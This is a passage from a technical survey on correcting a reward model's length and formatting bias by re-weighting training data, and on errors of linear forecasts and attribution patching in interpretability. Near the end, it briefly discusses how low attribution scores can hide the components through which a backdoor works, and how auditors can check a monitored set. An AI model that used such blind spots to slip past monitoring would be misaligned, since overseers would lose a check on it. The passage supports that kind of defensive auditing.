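*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger model, a reward model with a practical fault. A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The fault is that reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, partly because the answer marked as better is more often the longer one.

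The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by varying the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the wrong answer has the richer style on Hard. A model based on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 74,508 pairs, scored 87.6 per cent on Easy, 70.6 per cent on Normal and 42.4 per cent on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

The target was to raise the average loss on the Easy split and lower it on the Normal and Hard splits, in the ratio 2 : −1 : −2. The resulting weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3 per cent of them were negative. For a pair with a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swapped the two answers and made the weight positive. This isn't equivalent to a negative weight. If the model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, the swap makes the gradient about 20 times (e³) as large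 as the negative weight would.

The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with its own prompts.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 measurements | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, 15 measurements | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Weights based only on length | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |
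| SteerRM, on a different model | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | – |

The patterning rows are averages of five training runs, while the length row is a single run. The length baseline shows that patterning does more than penalise long answers, but Wang and colleagues did not tune that baseline, so a milder version might have done better. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a finished model without retraining it. Its best gain on Hard, 13.2 points, came when its developers used RM-Bench examples to find the features. Wang and colleagues checked both benchmarks when choosing their target and strength from a sweep, so neither is a fully independent test.

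The three-measurement version had a serious side effect on the part of RM-Bench with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on the Easy split of this part fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the fall from 44 points to 13 without reducing the overall gain on Hard.

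The target did not cover refusals, and a forecast of the average over a whole split could not reveal the problem. With 15 measurements, one for each split of five subject areas, the score on those questions fell by only 1.7 points, but the drop on RewardBench 2 was larger.

The data weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on other Gemma 2 models, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the sampling, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. The weights were not compared with ones calculated from gradients or an inverse Hessian. Because γ/t was about 167, the spring may have dominated the covariances, in which case gradient similarity could give much the same weights.

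### Direction and size

Neither patterning paper plots forecast sizes against measured ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that their linear forecast called for changes comparable to the losses themselves, and they rely on the theory only for the direction of the re-weighting. Their results for a second target, in the ratio 4 : −1 : −2 and at lower strength, allow a rough check:

| Split | First target: forecast change in loss | First target: change in accuracy | Second target: forecast change in loss | Second target: change in accuracy |
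|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2.0 | −14.0 | +1.6 | −6.8 |
| Normal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hard | −2.0 | +14.2 | −0.8 | +9.2 |

The forecast change on Hard is 2.5 times as large under the first target as under the second, but the accuracy gain is only 1.5 times as large. On Easy, the forecast change is 1.25 times as large and the drop in accuracy is twice as large. These ratios needn't match exactly, because accuracy isn't proportional to loss. A clearer problem is that accuracy on Normal fell slightly under both targets, even though loss was forecast to fall.

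The forecast for Normal under the first target, a fall of 1.0 in loss, was probably impossible. A loss can't be negative, so it would have had to start at 1.0 or more. A model that gave all answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69, and this one was right 70.6 per cent of the time, so its loss probably started below 1.0. Extrapolation error is therefore almost certain. The forecast also adds up the separate effects of thousands of pairs, which leaves out interactions between examples.

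### What happens when training continues

A susceptibility describes a posterior around one set of weights, so it does not measure how much the response would vary between training runs. Truong (2026) measured that variation directly in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, but changed the optimiser rather than the data. The paper treats two checkpoints as being in the same training state if they respond alike when training is disturbed and then continued.

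Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. From each checkpoint, Truong continued training three times with weight decay tripled for the first 200 steps and three times with it unchanged. Each run with tripled weight decay was paired with an unchanged run that used the same minibatches, so the difference in their test losses measured the effect of the tripling.

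At 500 steps, 93 per cent of the variance in the response came from differences between checkpoints and 7 per cent from randomness in the continued training. The checkpoints' share fell to 59 per cent at 1,000 steps and 53 per cent at 2,000. A perfect forecast of each checkpoint's average response would therefore have a correlation of about 0.97 with a single continuation at 500 steps, but only 0.73 at 2,000. The patterning experiments reduced this noise by averaging over runs, but an auditor of a large model will often have only one.

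Truong also tested whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients could identify a checkpoint in another run that would respond similarly. The measurements helped to predict responses within a run. Across runs, they improved the matching by 16 per cent, but 30 per cent of controls with shuffled measurements did at least as well. Measurements that predict responses in one run may therefore not do so reliably in another. Some average effects do transfer, however, as they did between Gemma models.

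Training may also not behave like sampling from a posterior. The covariance identity holds for fluctuations during training only if training reaches an equilibrium. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, analyse linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. Let a be the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The fluctuations correctly predict the response to a small push when a is below 1, but not when a is above 1, because some directions then receive no gradient from any example. A brief push then has a permanent effect, of relative size (a − 1)/a, which is one half when a = 2.

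A localized posterior does not show this behaviour because its spring creates an equilibrium. If new data add a slope g along such a direction, the posterior mean moves by tg/γ and stops. With t = 30 and γ = 300, as in the induction experiment, the shift is 0.1g. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 moves the weight by 10g in 10,000 steps, and the weight continues to drift after that. Weight decay would eventually stop the drift, but generally not where the spring would. Li and Goldenfeld prove their result for a linear model with simple random inputs, and nobody has shown how large the discrepancy is for a language model.

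### Near an abrupt change

On the tilted quartic loss, the linear forecast became gradually worse as the tilt grew. It can fail much more suddenly when a change in the data moves the posterior from one valley to another. Suppose t = 1,000 and two equally wide valleys, A and B, where the mean loss in B is 0.01 higher. Adding an amount h of new data lowers the loss in B by 0.1h relative to A. The share of the posterior in B is then

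1/(1 + exp(10 − 100h)).

At h = 0 the share is 0.00005 and its slope is 0.0045, so the linear forecast for h = 0.2 is a share of 0.001, but the true share is 0.99995. At h = 0.1 the posterior is evenly divided and the slope is 25, so the forecast for h = 0.2 is a share of 3, which is impossible. The forecast is far too small if we measure the slope before the switch and far too large if we measure it during the switch. A localized sampler that stays in valley A would not reveal either error.

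In Li and Goldenfeld's model, the susceptibility diverges at the threshold. When every batch contains every example, it equals a/(1 − a), which is 1 at a = 0.5, 9 at a = 0.9 and 99 at a = 0.99. At a = 1, linear response no longer applies. A sharp rise in susceptibility can therefore be a warning sign of this failure, and *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) uses such rises to detect changes in posterior structure in mixture models, reduced-rank regression and small neural networks.

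There is little direct evidence from network training. The induction experiment changed the point in training at which a circuit formed, but it used only four weights and included no numerical forecast. Truong's checkpoints were all taken before test accuracy first reached 95 per cent, in a task where accuracy rises abruptly. Small differences in the timing of that rise could explain why responses became less reproducible, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. None of these studies changed the data in small steps across a transition and compared the forecast with the outcome at each step.

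Hitchcock and colleagues define the susceptibility at data distributions other than the one used for training. This suggests that a researcher could replace one long extrapolation with a series of short ones, by measuring the susceptibility at several points along a planned change in the data and adding up the forecasts. Wang and Murfet similarly propose adjusting the data repeatedly during training, as new structure forms, but have not yet tried it. Either approach would follow a gradual bend in the response but would not predict a jump to a valley that the sampler has not visited.

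## Attribution patching compared with activation patching

An auditor can check a gradient forecast of an activation's effect on a model's answer by changing that activation and running the network once. This requires no retraining or long sampling, so researchers have been able to compare forecasts with exact effects across thousands of components.

### An intervention and its forecast

A language model should continue the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". If we change the second "Tom" to "Anna", the right answer becomes "Tom". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the first prompt with one attention head's output replaced by its stored value from the second. If this makes "Anna" less likely relative to "Tom", the head's output matters for the answer.

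Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt and a + δ its activation on the second. Let M be the measured output, such as the log-odds of "Anna" over "Tom", as a function of this one activation. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, because each neuron counts separately at each token. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with the first-order Taylor approximation

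Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

Two forward passes give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

### A saturated softmax

An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight on the first depends only on the difference s between the two scores:

σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with slope σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

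Suppose that s is 8, so the first position has a weight of 0.9997, and that a patch changes s to −8. Taking the weight itself as M, the two answers are

exact effect: σ(−8) − σ(8) = −0.9993

linear forecast: −16 × 0.000335 = −0.0054.

The patch moves almost all the attention to the other position, but the forecast is 186 times too small. If only one end of the patch is saturated, the error depends on the patch's direction. For a patch from 8 to 0, the exact effect is −0.50 and the forecast is −0.003. For a patch from 0 to 8, the exact effect is 0.50 and the forecast is 2, which is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

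The slope at s = 8 is correct, so this is extrapolation error. A degenerate loss isn't the cause, since the example has no training loss and no trained weights. Attribution patching multiplies by a slope near zero, so its forecast is far too small, whereas the influence function on the quartic loss divided by a curvature near zero and gave a forecast that was far too large.

### Weak correlations and missed components

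Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the linear forecast to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the forecasts explained little of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean that the forecasts were about twice as large as the exact effects. But a least-squares slope equals the correlation, here 0.52, times the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio must have been about 1.02, so the slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. However, they did show that the forecasts for the outlying edges were too large. When they changed the activation gradually, the output curved away from its initial slope.

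The same forecasts recovered circuits well. Circuits are the small sets of connections that perform a task. On two of three tasks, the forecasts agreed more closely with circuits identified by earlier researchers than did ACDC, a slower automated method based on exact patches. Recovering a circuit only requires its connections to rank near the top, so errors in the size of the forecasts matter less. The forecast fails completely when M is the divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs, which is a common choice. That divergence is at its minimum before the patch, so every gradient is zero, just as the first-order susceptibility of the loss was zero at a minimum.

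Kramár and colleagues traced many false negatives, components with a large effect but a small attribution score, to saturated attention. Their fix applies to patches of queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. It recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the linear forecast only for the rest of the network. In the two-position example, this gives the correct −0.9993. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

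Other false negatives came from cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the forecast overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the total comes out as 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the forecasts. With the later layer blocked, the neuron's forecast is 1.00, which raises the average, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant. They call the method with both repairs AtP*, and on the Pythia models it missed fewer important components than the plain forecast. The second repair helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

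### Adding the curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, proposed a more general correction. They split the error of the linear forecast into two parts:

Δ − ∇M·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, and the remainder Φ contains everything of third order and higher. If H changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the patch, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6 in magnitude.

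The correction adds the quadratic term to the forecast. It needs only the product Hδ, not all of H, and differentiating the scalar ∇M·δ gives that product. In the reported timings, the correction took nearly three times as long as the plain forecast. It doesn't require inverting H, so zero eigenvalues cause no problems.

A simpler correction would use only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than making no correction.

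They also define a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the linear forecast:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|).

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the forecasts that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the forecasts it flagged were that bad. A random bad forecast had a higher score than a random good one 70 per cent of the time. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes raised this figure above 97 per cent.

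In the saturated example, R is 8, so the threshold would catch the error. But for the patch from 0 to 8, the curvature at the starting point is zero, so R is also zero, even though the forecast is four times too large. A low R is therefore reassuring only if the curvature changes little along the patch.

### Gains and remaining errors

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included completing sentences with names, as in the prompt about Anna and Tom, and completing factual statements. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The last column gives the error from dividing the patch into five equal steps and applying the correction at each.

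| Model and task | Linear forecast | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction can change a circuit. For example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh largest exact effect, 0.77, but its linear estimate was 0.17, which ranked it 27th, outside most shortlists. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

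On Pythia-410M with names, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the patch was too large for one quadratic step. Using five steps fixed the overshoot, but the error levelled off at about 18 per cent.

The errors on facts are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the slope at points along the patch and converges to the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Gemma 2-2B its error was 40.6 per cent, against 40.7 for the five corrected steps. The two methods agree with each other but not with the exact effects, so a smoothly curved response probably isn't the cause. The response might jump within an interval too narrow for either method to sample. The exact patch and the gradient might also have measured different things, for example if they didn't refer to quite the same activation.

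Exact measurements can correct such errors without explaining them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched some heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts, measured how far the forecasts were off, and used those errors to correct each head's average forecast on new prompts. For prompts involving facts, this reduced the error in the averages by 75 to 79 per cent on two Qwen models. For prompts involving names, it increased the error by 52 per cent on one of the models, probably because the calibration measurements were unrepresentative.

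### Gradients at the midpoint

Taking the slope halfway along the patch removes the quadratic error without computing any curvature. Let w and H be the gradient and second derivatives at the midpoint m = a + δ/2. The two ends of the patch are then at m ± δ/2, and

M(m ± δ/2) = M(m) ± ½ w·δ + ⅛ δᵀHδ + terms of third order.

Subtracting one end from the other cancels the quadratic term, so the error in w·δ starts at third order. The table compares the estimates for the softmax weight on a small patch and on the saturated patch.

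| Estimate | s from 2 to 1 | s from 8 to −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −0.150 | −0.999 |
| Slope at the start | −0.105 | −0.005 |
| Slope at the start, one correction | −0.145 | −0.048 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.150 | −0.949 |
| Slope at the midpoint | −0.149 | −4.000 |

The midpoint slope works very well for the small patch, but it is four times too big for the large one because the midpoint falls on the steepest part of the curve.

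In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that this cancellation holds when the patch replaces a whole state but generally fails when it replaces only part of one. If the patch moves the activation by v instead of the full δ, the quadratic error of the midpoint forecast is

½ vᵀH(v − δ),

which is zero for v = δ. Suppose that M is the product xy and that the patch moves (x, y) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The midpoint gradient is (½, ½), and it correctly predicts an effect of 1 for the whole patch. If we patch only x, the product stays at zero, but the midpoint forecast is ½. The gradient at the starting point is zero, which is right for the part and wrong for the whole.

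Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on the last state before the output, where the effect of a whole patch is known exactly. They patched each pair of prompts in both directions. In that design, the midpoint forecast should have half the average error of the starting-point forecast, with the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of the errors was −0.52.

Midpoint slopes are not an efficient way to screen many components. To find the slope at one head's midpoint, a researcher has to run the network with only that head moved halfway, when a single run with the head moved all the way would give the exact effect. A midpoint gradient saves computation only when the researcher wants to predict the effects of many different parts of the same state.

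The curvature correction has a similar difficulty. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for five steps, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. They describe a faster version that computes Hδ for all heads at once and then takes each head's share of the result, but that share includes interactions between heads. If x and y in the product above are the outputs of two heads, patching either one alone has no effect, but the faster version gives each a correction of ½. For a short list of components, exact patches are simpler and more reliable.

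### Near-zero scores

The most serious failure so far comes from robotics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for instance by replacing "left" with "right", and compared linear forecasts with the effects of exact patches on selected layers. The correlation was 0.95 for one model, GR00T N1.7, and 0.09 for the other, π0.5. In four layers of π0.5, the forecasts for reversed directions were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.10. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect in those four layers but did not test for one.

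A near-zero attribution score therefore does not show that a component is irrelevant. The risk is greatest when a safety argument relies on some components playing no part in a behaviour, such as the claim that a backdoor doesn't work through the heads outside a monitored set. Checking the high-scoring heads with exact patches exposes any that are irrelevant, but it misses important heads that scored low. An auditor who makes such a claim should patch the supposedly irrelevant components exactly, on prompts that trigger the behaviour.

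When there are too many low-scoring components to patch one by one, the auditor can use Kramár and colleagues' test. The auditor patches random groups of these components and compares the average effect of the groups that include a given component with that of the groups that don't. From these differences, the auditor calculates an upper bound on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level. The bound assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

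That assumption fails for redundant heads, as it did for redundant training data. Patching one head at a time would then show little or no effect, even with exact patches, so the auditor would have to patch the heads together.
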